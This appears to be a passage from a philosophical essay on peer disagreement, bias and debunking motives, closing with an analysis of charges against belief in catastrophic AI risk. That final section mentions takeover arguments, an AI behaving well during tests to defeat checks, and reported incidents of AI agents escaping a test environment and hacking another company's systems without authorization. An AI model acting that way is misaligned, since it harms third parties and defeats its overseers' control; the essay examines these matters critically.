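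General knowledge about a type of person isn't enough either. Parents tend to overrate their children, but suppose Aksel's father judges music contests for a living and has been trained to avoid favouring his own students. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, one that counteracts a bias. People who expect their opponents to be biased seldom look for enlightening factors, so their failure to notice any is weak evidence that there are none. People also tend to explain others' behaviour by character rather than circumstances. If a cyclist crashes on a corner, we assume he is reckless, though he may be a good rider who was late for an appointment.

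### Looking for bias in oneself

The philosopher Richard Fumerton thinks he has more self-knowledge than many other academics, and therefore a more neutral view of philosophical and political questions. He concludes that he can sometimes partly discount the fact that respected people disagree with him. Ballantyne responds with research on the bias blind spot. People usually check themselves for bias by introspection, which usually doesn't detect it. They may also remember how hard they tried to be fair and mistake the effort for success.

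This can distort a calculation that looks careful, as the example of the two judges shows. Suppose Ada only suspects bias, and thinks there is a 50% chance that knowing the family has lowered Ben's reliability to 60% and a 10% chance that it has done the same to hers. She then treats Ben as right 70% of the time and herself as right 78% of the time, so her confidence that she is right in this case is about 0.60. If she has no evidence that she is less vulnerable to bias than Ben, it should be 0.5.

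Ballantyne doubts that people can easily correct for the blind spot. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own first judgment, but the exercise can leave people more convinced that they were right. Ballantyne concludes that discounting a peer is justified less often than people suppose, and that most of us should hold our controversial beliefs with less confidence. Anyone who relies on bias to explain away disagreement has to answer his argument. A steadfast philosopher who thinks that the original evidence is enough could resist his conclusion, because she can keep her belief without discounting her peer.

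He exempts easy cases, such as Aksel's father and climate researchers paid by the oil industry. Ada's case is fairly easy too, because she can look up how both judges did with trainees whose families they knew. She could also recuse herself, a practice Ballantyne admires, and ask a colleague to compare the two records with the names removed. No such records exist for disputes about politics and ethics.

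### Ann and Beth

Elga denies that giving peers equal weight requires everyone to suspend judgment about almost anything that intelligent people dispute, though it seems to. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants, and whether rights are important in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. Ann therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is, and Beth presumably thinks the same of Ann.

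This seems to let people dismiss their opponents too easily. On Elga's view, if Ann thinks that Beth has been wrong often enough about related questions, Beth's disagreement should make Ann more confident. If Ann thinks that she is right about such questions 80% of the time and Beth only 30%, learning that Beth disagrees raises Ann's confidence from 80% to about 90%. Beth can reason the same way about Ann, so each friend becomes more confident when she learns that the other disagrees.

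Ann also formed her low opinion of Beth by comparing Beth's answers with her own, a method Elga called absurd in the horse race case. If she had started by treating Beth as a peer and they had discussed the questions one at a time, she would have had to move her credence to 0.5 on each. She would then have reached abortion with no evidence that Beth was the worse judge.

Elga considers a similar objection, that Ann should treat the whole cluster of questions as a single dispute. He replies that if she sets aside her views on all of them, so little of her ethical outlook remains that there is no fact about how reliable she would think Beth is. Ann can't judge this from Beth's talent for mathematics or film criticism, because she has also set aside her opinions about which talents go with good moral judgment. The equal weight view therefore doesn't settle how Ann should respond to the larger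 disagreement.

That may be correct, but the lack of a verdict is not a reason to discount Beth. If Ann has no independent reason to suspect that she is wrong, Vavova's principle lets her keep her view. It doesn't entitle her to become more confident, or to say that she has explained away Beth's disagreement. Ann can also separate some of the questions from the rest. Elga's list includes the age at which humans begin to feel pain, which is largely a scientific question, and Ann could ask how well each of them has judged other scientific questions. Elga accepts that friends whose disagreement is less deep may have to give each other's views significant weight, and that his view requires more deference than most people show.

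Suppose Ann got all her views on these subjects from one household and Beth got hers from another. Beth's answers about souls, infants and rights may then all reflect a single difference in upbringing, which Ann has counted several times as if each answer were a separate sign of poor judgment.

### The weight of numbers

People can make the same mistake when they count how many people hold each view. Elga accepts that if 99 peers have independently reached the opposite conclusion to yours, their judgment should far outweigh your own. Even one extra judge should lower Ada's confidence from 0.5 to 0.2 if that judge is independent, is also right 80% of the time, and agrees with an unbiased Ben.

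But the extra judge must be independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that you cheat in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three classmates, all equally good at logic. Two have the same answer and the third has the opposite one. You would go with the majority, unless you had seen one of the two copy from the other. Jennifer Lackey objects that a copied opinion can still add some evidence, for example if the copier checked the answer or had reason to think his neighbour reliable. Barnett can allow for this, because on his account an opinion adds some evidence unless you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinion it depends on.

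People's opinions can also depend on a shared source when nobody has copied anyone else. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, while Dawn goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and we can suppose that nobody misapplies them. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female and the millions say that it is male, so one of the methods is wrong about this chicken. Since the methods are equally reliable, cases where only Dawn's is wrong must be about as common as cases where only the other is wrong. An onlooker should therefore give each answer a probability of 0.5, even though millions of people disagree with Dawn.

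Similarly, a thousand people who learned a doctrine from one teacher may count for little more than the teacher alone. How much more they count depends on whether they would have spoken up if he had been wrong. Suppose Ada disagrees with a teacher who, like her, is right 80% of the time, and his thousand pupils all repeat his answer. If they would have repeated anything he said, her confidence in her own answer should stay at 0.5. But suppose each pupil had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a mistake and saying so, and none would have objected to a correct answer. If the teacher was wrong, there was about a 37% chance that no pupil would object, so their agreement should lower Ada's confidence to about 0.27. One more equally reliable, independent judge who agreed with the teacher would have lowered it further.

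Discounting the crowd in this way gives Ada no reason to distrust its source, which may have excellent evidence. She must also treat her own supporters the same way. If a thousand people agree with her because they all read the same textbook she did, their agreement adds little to the textbook's evidence, so she can't use their number to outweigh the teacher's pupils.

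## Explaining an opponent's motives in place of answering

Ada could look up Ben's record before she discounted his opinion. People who argue about politics or religion seldom have such a record, and they often explain why an opponent is wrong before anyone has shown that he is. In his essay collection *God in the Dock*, C. S. Lewis calls this habit Bulverism, after its imaginary founder, Ezekiel Bulver. When Bulver was five, he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answered that his father only said so because he was a man. Bulver concluded that he need never refute anybody, and could succeed by assuming that an opponent was wrong and explaining the error.

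As a first-year student, Clark had a humanities professor who dismissed Christianity on the grounds that St Paul had invented it and that Paul's vision on the road to Damascus was an epileptic seizure. Clark notes that people who argue like this tend to imagine that psychological impulses drive their opponents while they themselves coolly weigh the evidence.

### Doing the sum first

Lewis insists that you must show that a man is wrong before you explain why he is wrong. Suppose he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance, and you wonder whether this is wishful thinking. You can find out only by working through the sum yourself, not by studying his psychology. His wishes matter only if his arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake. You can't assume that a belief is false because it suits the believer, since it is impossible for everyone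 to be disappointed about everything.

This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But suppose a shopkeeper who can't see them has to decide whether to give the man credit. If he has announced a large balance 20 times before and the bank confirmed it only five times, she should put little trust in the 21st announcement. She concludes only that his word is poor evidence, so she doesn't need to show that he is wrong. Lewis's rule that one must show that someone is wrong before explaining why applies to people who claim to be explaining an error, not to those who offer only an undercutting defeater.

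Lewis also thinks that causes can sometimes discredit a belief. In the same essay he says that a belief is worthless if causes can account for it entirely, without reasons. He uses this principle to argue, much as Plantinga later did, that naturalists undermine their own reasoning.

### When every objection is a symptom

Some theories include an explanation of why people reject them. In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudo-science, Popper (1957) recalls that in Vienna in 1919 admirers of Marx blamed disbelief in his theory on class interest, and admirers of Freud blamed disbelief in his on untreated repressions. Popper was then working with the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained much of human behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child,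 and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now add this case to that experience.

Popper gave the example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian can say that the first suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both felt inferior, so the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein, by contrast, had predicted that starlight would bend as it passed the sun, and astronomers photographing the 1919 eclipse could have found that it didn't. Popper concluded that being impossible to refute is a vice in a theory, not a virtue. He still thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that untestable ideas can become testable.

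His complaint about how such theories treat objectors doesn't depend on his view of what counts as science. Suppose an analyst says that patients who reject his theory do so because they are repressed. Patients would reject the theory about as often if it were true as if it were false, so their rejection is little evidence either way. The analyst can't use repression to discount their objections either, because his only evidence of repression is that they object. It would help if he specified in advance some signs of repression that don't depend on what a patient thinks of the theory. If patients without those signs rejected the theory just as often as patients with them, he would need another explanation.

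### When two charges cancel

Lewis calls Bulverism a "truly democratic game" because everyone can play it. He had heard people dismiss Christianity on the grounds that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise poor workers a reward in another world. He could reply that modern people have every reason to convince themselves that rejecting Christian morality carries no eternal penalty. Capitalists and Communists can also each attribute the other's economic views to what the other wants. Lewis thinks this gets nobody nearer to the truth.

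That would follow if the charges always cancelled, but both sides can make a charge without both charges being equally good. Anyone can accuse anyone else of theft, for example, and some of those accusations are true. Charges against opposing sides cancel if they are equally well supported and would do equal damage if true.

Suppose Dunn and Reyes sit on a committee that approves transport schemes, about half of which keep to their budgets. Dunn says a new tram line will keep to its budget, and Reyes says it won't. A construction company paid for Dunn's election campaign and a bus company paid for Reyes's, and each blames the other's forecast on the other's donor. Suppose also that each is right 80% of the time when donors have no influence on the forecast and 50% of the time when they do. If there is an even chance that a donor influenced each forecast, each is right 65% of the time, so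 a listener with no other evidence should be undecided.

Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the bus company influenced Reyes. She is then right 77% of the time, and the listener should be about 64% confident in her forecast. The result would be the same if the two charges were equally well supported but the bus company's influence lowered Reyes's accuracy only to 74%. Two charges don't balance merely because they sound alike, though a serious charge with weak evidence can balance a milder one with strong evidence.

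Even charges that cancel in one dispute can affect what the listener should believe in another. Suppose Dunn and Reyes agree about another scheme, and an official who has no donors and is right 80% of the time disagrees with them. If the two politicians are also right 80% of the time, and all three make their mistakes independently, the listener should be 80% confident that the politicians are right. If donors have reduced each politician's accuracy to 65%, she should be only 46% confident and lean slightly towards the official.

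A journalist could check whether there is a real asymmetry by looking up 80 earlier forecasts by each politician, half of them about schemes in which that politician's donor had a stake. Suppose that when the donors had no stake, Dunn and Reyes were each right 32 times out of 40. When the donors had a stake, Reyes was again right 32 times, but Dunn was right only 20 times, because he always predicted that his donor's scheme would keep to its budget. Dunn's forecast for the tram line is then no evidence, and the listener should be 80% confident in Reyes's.

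The journalist can reach this result without any opinion about the tram line, because the published accounts show which earlier schemes kept to their budgets. She should also check whether Dunn's donor took on schemes whose costs were harder to predict, perhaps by looking at how well Reyes forecast the costs of those same schemes.

### Arguments and testimony

If Dunn publishes a detailed costing, a listener who can follow it and check the prices does not need to know who paid for his campaign. His motives matter much more when she has to take his word for something.

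Scientific reports usually contain both arguments and testimony. Suppose a company pays a chemist to test whether its water filters remove lead, and he reports that they removed 96% of it on average in eight trials. A reader can check the average from the eight figures, and the fee has no bearing on whether it is correct. But she has to trust that he ran the trials as he describes and that there were only eight. If he ran twelve and left out the four worst, she could not tell from his arithmetic.

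Some invented numbers show how much the fee might matter. An independent chemist reports success with probability 0.9 if the filters work and 0.1 if they don't. For the paid chemist, the figures are 0.95 and 0.5. An undecided reader should become 90% confident that the filters work if the independent chemist reports success, but only about 66% confident if the paid one does. This discount doesn't apply when the paid chemist speaks against his own interest, as with Aksel's father.

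The participants in Barnes and colleagues' experiments lost about as much confidence over a financial interest as over a flaw in the study, but a flaw weakens the result no matter who paid for the research, while a financial interest gives readers a reason to look for flaws and omissions. Readers will have to rely less on the chemist's word if he publishes his plan before the trials and all of his readings afterwards. If a laboratory with no stake in the filters repeats the work and gets the same result, readers have little reason left to worry about his fee.

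The line between argument and testimony isn't always clear. Few voters can check the model behind a 300-page cost estimate, so most trust somebody's choice of assumptions. A lobbyist can also offer ten sound arguments for a bill and leave out better ones against it. His audience can check each argument he gives, but they have to look elsewhere to find out what he omitted.

### Suspiciously convenient beliefs

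The advice to ignore people's motives and answer only their arguments is popular. Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, rejects it, using four imaginary people from across the political spectrum:

- Connor, a billionaire, believes that taxing income is theft.
- Amy, a conservative judge, believes that judges should follow the plain original meaning of the law, and she keeps finding that this meaning supports the rulings she would like.
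- Bernie, a socialist politician with close ties to trade unions, believes that the tariffs they want don't hurt the poor abroad, although many economists say they do.
- Jennifer, a religious philosopher, believes that neither disagreement nor irrelevant influences should shake anyone's faith.

All four are sincere and have sophisticated arguments, but their beliefs are suspicious because they suit the people who hold them so well. Connor, for instance, never has to choose between justice and his money, and Bernie never has to choose between American workers and poorer people elsewhere.

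Worsnip thinks such convenience is evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the wish to believe something affects how a person gathers and weighs evidence. Psychologists have found this in people of all political views and levels of education. Someone who reasons this way feels as if she is following the evidence. Her convenient beliefs are just the ones we would expect motivated reasoning to produce. Without motivated reasoning, it would be something of a coincidence that the evidence led her to them. The coincidence becomes harder to accept when her convenient beliefs form a pattern, as Amy's do.

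The strength of this evidence depends on what an unbiased person would have concluded. Suppose Amy, a judge, liked the result in all of her last ten cases, and that a biased judge would like the result 90% of the time and an unbiased one 50%. Her record is then about 357 times as likely if she is biased. But if legislators who shared her outlook wrote most of the laws, an unbiased judge might like the result 80% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 3.

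Worsnip then argues that evidence of motivated reasoning is evidence of irrationality, and that people should lose some confidence in a belief when they get evidence that it is irrational. His opponents, like defenders of the right-reasons view of disagreement, say that only the actual strength of the arguments about taxation should matter to Connor. Worsnip thinks this view is tempting because philosophers often start by asking what an ideally rational person would do. Such a person never misjudges an argument, so a warning about bias could only mislead her. But real people do misjudge arguments, and warnings often help them correct their mistakes.

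The philosopher Eyal Tal tries to extend the opponents' view to real people. He argues that the warning about bias is misleading if Connor's belief is rational, and superfluous if it is irrational, since Connor ought to give up an irrational belief anyway. Tal concludes that Connor should ignore the warning in both cases. Worsnip replies that a superfluous warning, in the sense of one that supports a conclusion Connor should already have reached, can still be useful because he hasn't reached it.

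Worsnip also considers what happens when people try to follow the opponents' rule. To apply it, Connor has to judge whether the arguments support his belief, and if his reasoning was motivated, he has already persuaded himself that they do. Checking them again may not help, because the same wish can affect the second check. His opponents can answer that Connor is then misapplying the rule. Worsnip thinks a rule's effects on people who try to follow it count against the rule itself, partly because he holds that such rules are true partly because of how well they serve our purposes. That last claim is controversial, but he doesn't seem to need it. Connor is in much the same position as the sleepless nurse, who should distrust her sum because she can't tell from the inside whether she did it properly.

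Worsnip adds that it is often hard to show exactly what is wrong with a convenient argument, since it may rest on a premise about values or give slightly too much weight to some of the evidence. He is right that this difficulty doesn't oblige anyone to accept the argument. But critics of these arguments also rely on premises about values. Worsnip suspects that some philosophers deny that convenience matters because denying it helps them defend their own suspicious views. They could reply that his view is convenient for anyone who wants to dismiss their politics or religion. Both suspicions may be correct, but both sides still have to answer the arguments about ideal reasoners.

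The charge against Connor also doesn't apply to everyone who agrees with him. A librarian whose salary is publicly funded might believe that taxing income is theft. Her belief isn't convenient in the same way, so anyone who wants to reject it will have to discuss taxation.

### Legitimate uses of motives

Worsnip leaves open whether it is ever morally wrong to question people's motives, though he doubts it. There are at least four good reasons to consider them:

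- A listener who can't check a claim has to decide whom to trust, and motives are part of the evidence about that.
- Someone who gives advice or reports research should disclose any interest in the outcome, so that others know what to check.
- Once somebody has shown that a claim is mistaken, the motive behind it may indicate where to look for similar mistakes. If a treasurer has overstated one grant because he wants the club to look rich, the members should recheck the others.
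- People can ask which of their own beliefs are suspiciously convenient.

The last of these is the hardest because of the bias blind spot. Connor could start by looking for consequences of his premises that he wouldn't like. If he thinks taxation is theft because nobody may take property without the owner's consent, he can ask whether anyone took the land under his factories from earlier owners without their consent. If he accepts that he may owe their descendants something, he has some evidence that he isn't just protecting his money. If he suddenly finds that consent matters less than he thought, he has a reason to distrust his argument about taxes.

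## Charges against belief in catastrophic AI risk

Worsnip is suspicious of Connor's view of taxation because it suits Connor so well. The venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", is similarly suspicious of warnings about AI because some come from companies that might profit from them. Other critics trace belief in catastrophic AI risk to religion, science fiction, an ideology, or the money and social pressure of a small community. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale.

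A debunking charge might undermine a warning that people take on trust, someone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or an argument that catastrophe is likely. Critics rarely say which of these they mean.

### Apocalyptic religion

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds that popular books on robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope of living there in a purified body. Geraci and Robinson later wrote that people who advocate uploading immortal minds into machines "have engaged in religious work".

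Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, extends the comparison from people who hope for salvation to people who dread extinction. For a sceptic, he says, a conference on the threats from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work) is like "a church service for someone else's faith". He reports an unshakable belief in imagined threats, and a ritual in which anyone who raises a doubt first apologizes for sounding like a sceptic. But he also says the people he meets there are well-meaning experts, not frauds. A contributor to the Social Science Research Council's website goes further and concludes that, because the predicted AI apocalypse resembles earlier ones, the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

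The causal claim is that people believe in catastrophic AI risk because of an old habit of imagining the end of the world, whatever the evidence about AI. Religion News Service suggests this could work because talk of the end times can comfort believers, who feel they are on the side of the one with the power to destroy. This might explain the belief among people who build AI while warning about it, but it explains it less well among people who want to stop building it.

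Otherwise the evidence is mostly that the belief resembles false predictions of disaster, which true predictions also do. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how, right after the First World War, nearly every Western pundit began to worry that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilization. That fear looked apocalyptic too, but it came from what machine guns had just done to a generation of soldiers.

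The charge is more persuasive as a point about track records. Geraci remarks in *Engineering Prophecies* that prophetic books "don't have much track record at producing apocalyptic outcomes". Someone who knows only that a confident group is predicting the end of the world should think the prediction very unlikely. This record is a little less informative than it looks, because nobody would be left to note a correct prediction of human extinction. Believers can also reply that they infer the danger from how AI systems work, not from scripture. If so, the failures of prophets don't show much about the believers' reliability, and a critic has to examine the inference.

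### Science fiction

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, describes AI takeover scenarios as "based less on science than science fiction". Salvaggio thinks talk of extinction persuades lawmakers and journalists because it confirms beliefs they formed through decades of fiction, from the robot play *R.U.R.* to the film *Her*.

Critics can point to fiction that believers themselves have written. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first and best-known people to warn of extinction, has written millions of words of fan fiction to convey his worldview and fears, according to Arc. He and Nate Soares devote one of the three parts of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to a story about an AI named Sable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables and analogies where a reader would expect evidence.

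This shows that Yudkowsky uses fiction to spread his belief, not that he got it from fiction. The charge is more of a problem for his readers, since a vivid story can make an outcome feel more probable than it is. If a story about an AI takeover has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, every step sounds plausible, but the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A reader who based her estimate on how believable the story felt should lower it. The storyteller can reasonably answer that he was illustrating one route to disaster among many. But the story gives no reason to think that the routes taken together are likely, so the reader has to look for that reason in the book's arguments.

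Fiction can also lead people to underestimate the risk. Humans usually win in films about killer robots, which may leave viewers too hopeful. An estimate of the risk that comes from films is therefore unreliable, but it could be too low. If a film only gave a researcher the idea that AI could be catastrophic, that has no bearing on her case for it, just as Kekulé's dream has no bearing on the evidence that benzene is a ring.

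### A small community

The philosopher David Thorstad examines how effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, form their opinions. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)*, notes that they have billions of dollars of pledged funding. They have used it to found institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and to offer $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about the risks of AI. "Money talks", he writes, and he thinks it distorts research in three ways:

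- It buys prestige for authors and topics that scholars would otherwise take less seriously.
- It draws researchers to AI safety who would rather study something else.
- It tilts published opinion towards what funders believe, either because researchers want to please them or because funders reward work that they already find convincing.

Thorstad adds that much of this work appears on blogs and forums, where no independent expert can reject it, and that members defer too much to celebrities such as Yudkowsky. He presents these points as sketches, not full defences.

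If he is right, the number of people in the movement who believe in the risk is poor evidence for it. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* concedes that there is "almost certainly some self-selection bias", since people who think the subject is bad science fiction tend not to join. If 1,000 people study the argument for catastrophe and the 100 who find it convincing form a society, a visitor who polls the society will find that everyone agrees, although the argument convinced only a tenth of those who studied it. As with the party for people who believe that whales are mammals, selection doesn't explain why any particular member holds the belief, and that member may have excellent reasons for it.

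The three distortions also do different amounts of damage. If funders pay for 50 papers on AI and none on volcanoes, the number of papers doesn't show that AI is the greater danger, but the imbalance doesn't weaken any paper's argument. Funders do more damage if they turn away anyone who concludes that the risk is small, because readers then see only part of the evidence, like those who saw eight of the chemist's twelve trials.

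In reply, *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* says that its author once wondered whether the movement had adopted its ideas without checking them, but was reassured by getting to know its leaders. He works within the movement, though, so his impression is the kind of testimony that Thorstad distrusts. A more relevant reply is that much more money goes into building AI than into making it safe. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Haimes estimates that about $180 million went to AI safety in 2024, compared with $150 billion of private investment in AI. The comparison is rough, because investors mostly pay for products rather than research on whether AI is dangerous. Still, anyone who discounts a safety researcher's opinion because of her grant should also discount the opinions of people whose salaries depend on AI's success.

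### An ideology

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They say that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

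Their main target is the project of building AGI, not the belief that it might kill everyone. The charge also applies to that belief because some of the same movements, especially rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, have promoted both. Longtermists think making the distant future go well should be a moral priority, so to them extinction is terrible partly because it would prevent so many future people from existing.

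The history they trace could explain why someone cares so much about a small chance of extinction, but it doesn't follow that she will overestimate that chance. A critic who wants to undermine her estimate needs a further claim about how her values affected it, perhaps that she has spent years imagining how the world could end and none imagining how it could survive. He could test this by asking for estimates from people who know as much about AI as she does but don't share her values. If their estimates are much lower, she has some reason to suspect her own, although their values might have misled them instead.

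The eugenicists' views don't settle what an AI would do, just as the Nazis' campaign against smoking didn't settle whether cigarettes cause cancer. A believer can add that people don't have to be longtermists to object to the death of everyone now alive. Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers work on well-defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build an all-knowing system. Many people who fear a catastrophe would welcome it if companies followed this advice.

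### Attention and favourable rules

Sacks made the best-known version of the commercial charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets regulators to serve its interests. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a May 2025 podcast, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks called losing control of superintelligence a legitimate worry, but one that people had hyped far beyond the evidence.

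Andrew Ng lists several motives for raising alarm about AI. Companies can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors, or to impress investors by implying that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention. Some people start with mild warnings, enjoy the praise and become more alarmist, and then feel bound to stay consistent. This could happen to someone entirely sincere. Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says this is why he usually prefers to argue about policies.

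The evidence for the charge is mainly that the accused stand to benefit. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that he wants compulsory audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a startup, but that he doesn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic money. Jon Elster would object that this doesn't show that the benefit to Anthropic explains Amodei's support for audits. Sacks invests in technology companies, so he may have interests of his own.

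Today's companies also cannot have invented the fear to sell their products. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* dates the basic argument for extinction mostly to blogs and mailing lists from 2005 to 2008, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Commercial interest might explain why companies repeat the argument now and how loudly, so the charge mainly undermines the companies' testimony.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a speaker's incentives can affect the strength of a warning as evidence. Suppose a company would issue a warning with probability 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.5 if it isn't, because warnings are good for business either way. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.2. A warning that would seriously harm the speaker's interests might have a probability of 0.2 if the risk is real and 0.02 if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 10. The table shows how much each warning would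 raise a listener's probability that the risk is real, starting from 10%.

| Warning | Probability if the risk is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good for business | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Slightly costly | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 18% |
| Very costly | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 | 53% |

So the commercial charge is best tested by looking for warnings that cost the speaker something.

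### Statements against interest

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the automation of AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace progress deliberately. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quoted another signatory, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, as saying that it is by default in companies' interest "to push the accelerator all the way down".

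Signing the letter was less against the employees' interest than that makes it sound. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with supportive statements (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), so their staff had little to fear. Signing may have taken more courage at Meta, which declined to comment. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) adds that government-backed management of advanced AI could give the leading companies a large part in writing the rules. A ratio nearer 2 than 10 seems right, and the 1,171 signatures aren't independent evidence, because they come from colleagues who discuss the subject every day.

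The employees' letter also didn't mention extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that he would have been more explicit, but he recognizes that the restraint allowed people with different views to sign. He takes the letter to show that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and are "terrified" of what might follow. That is a fair reading of what they expect, but "terrified" fits some signatories better than others. The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race", while Danny Sawyer of Google said that pacing might do more harm than good.

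A developer that withholds a finished model gives up revenue, which can be a greater sacrifice than signing a statement. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for the government. He added that caution would be "good business" for them, since they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers dislike unpredictable models. He has a point, because withholding a release shows that the developer expects some kind of trouble, which might only be a lawsuit. But if slowing down is merely good business and failing to slow down is proof of regulatory capture, nothing the companies do can count as evidence of sincerity.

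Amodei and the other signatories would say that no company can slow down unless its rivals do too. Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO", the company's planned public sale of shares. Delaying the IPO would have been good evidence of sincerity, because an insincere executive would hardly ever do it. Going ahead is weaker evidence of insincerity, because a worried executive might also go ahead if he expected his rivals to carry on.

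Employees who resign in protest give up their salaries and any unvested shares. The more they give up, the harder it is to believe that they are acting for gain. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Townhall points out that he had worked there for no more than four months, and that he had earlier held a scholarship from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. These facts raise the possibility that he was already worried when he joined, in which case his resignation reveals less about what he saw inside the company. They don't show that he was insincere.

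Even a statement that greatly harms the speaker's interests shows only that he believes it. People have given up far more than shares for false religions. Statements against interest therefore help to answer Sacks, but not a critic who thinks that believers are sincere and have been misled by a story or by their friends' opinions.

### Setting testimony aside

A reader could disregard everyone's testimony and look only at the argument, which is roughly that a superintelligent AI may end up with a goal its makers didn't intend, and that keeping humans alive won't be the most efficient way to achieve it. According to Lawfare, this argument depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI's aims with ours, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

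As a simplification, these can be treated as three steps that must all go badly for a catastrophe to happen. If each step is 90% likely, the chance of catastrophe is 73%, and if each is 50% likely, it is 12.5%. Soares puts it "above 95 percent", according to *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, which would require each step to be about 98% likely. Nobody can look these probabilities up, so people have to use their judgment, which may have been influenced by the company they keep. The charges about fiction and community therefore still matter to someone who has stopped listening to experts, because she has to ask what shaped her own sense of what is plausible.

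Critics can also attack the argument directly. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims without adequate support and a tendency to describe AI as if it were human. If they are right, those papers are weak whatever led people to write them. But they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that most of the debate takes place elsewhere.

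*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that scepticism about the risk has received little rigorous academic treatment, and it reconstructs and assesses three common arguments for it. One is the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. That would be a reason to talk about extinction less, but it doesn't make extinction less likely. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument does bear on the probability, because people may have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. If there are three independent chances, each with a 50% probability of success, all three will fail only 12.5% of the time. The argument is much weaker if a single fault, such as an AI's ability to behave well during tests, could defeat every check.

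There is also some direct evidence about how AI systems behave. In 2026, AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's systems, among other well-documented actions that nobody had authorized. These incidents show that an AI pursuing a task can do serious harm that its developers neither wanted nor prevented, so such behaviour is no longer confined to fiction. They don't show that AI systems will seek power for its own sake, that AI systems could defeat a determined human effort to stop them, or that better training methods won't fix the problem. People who expected a catastrophe and people who expected only a new sort of computer crime both predicted such incidents. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence against the view that AI would simply do as it was told than for either of the other two views.

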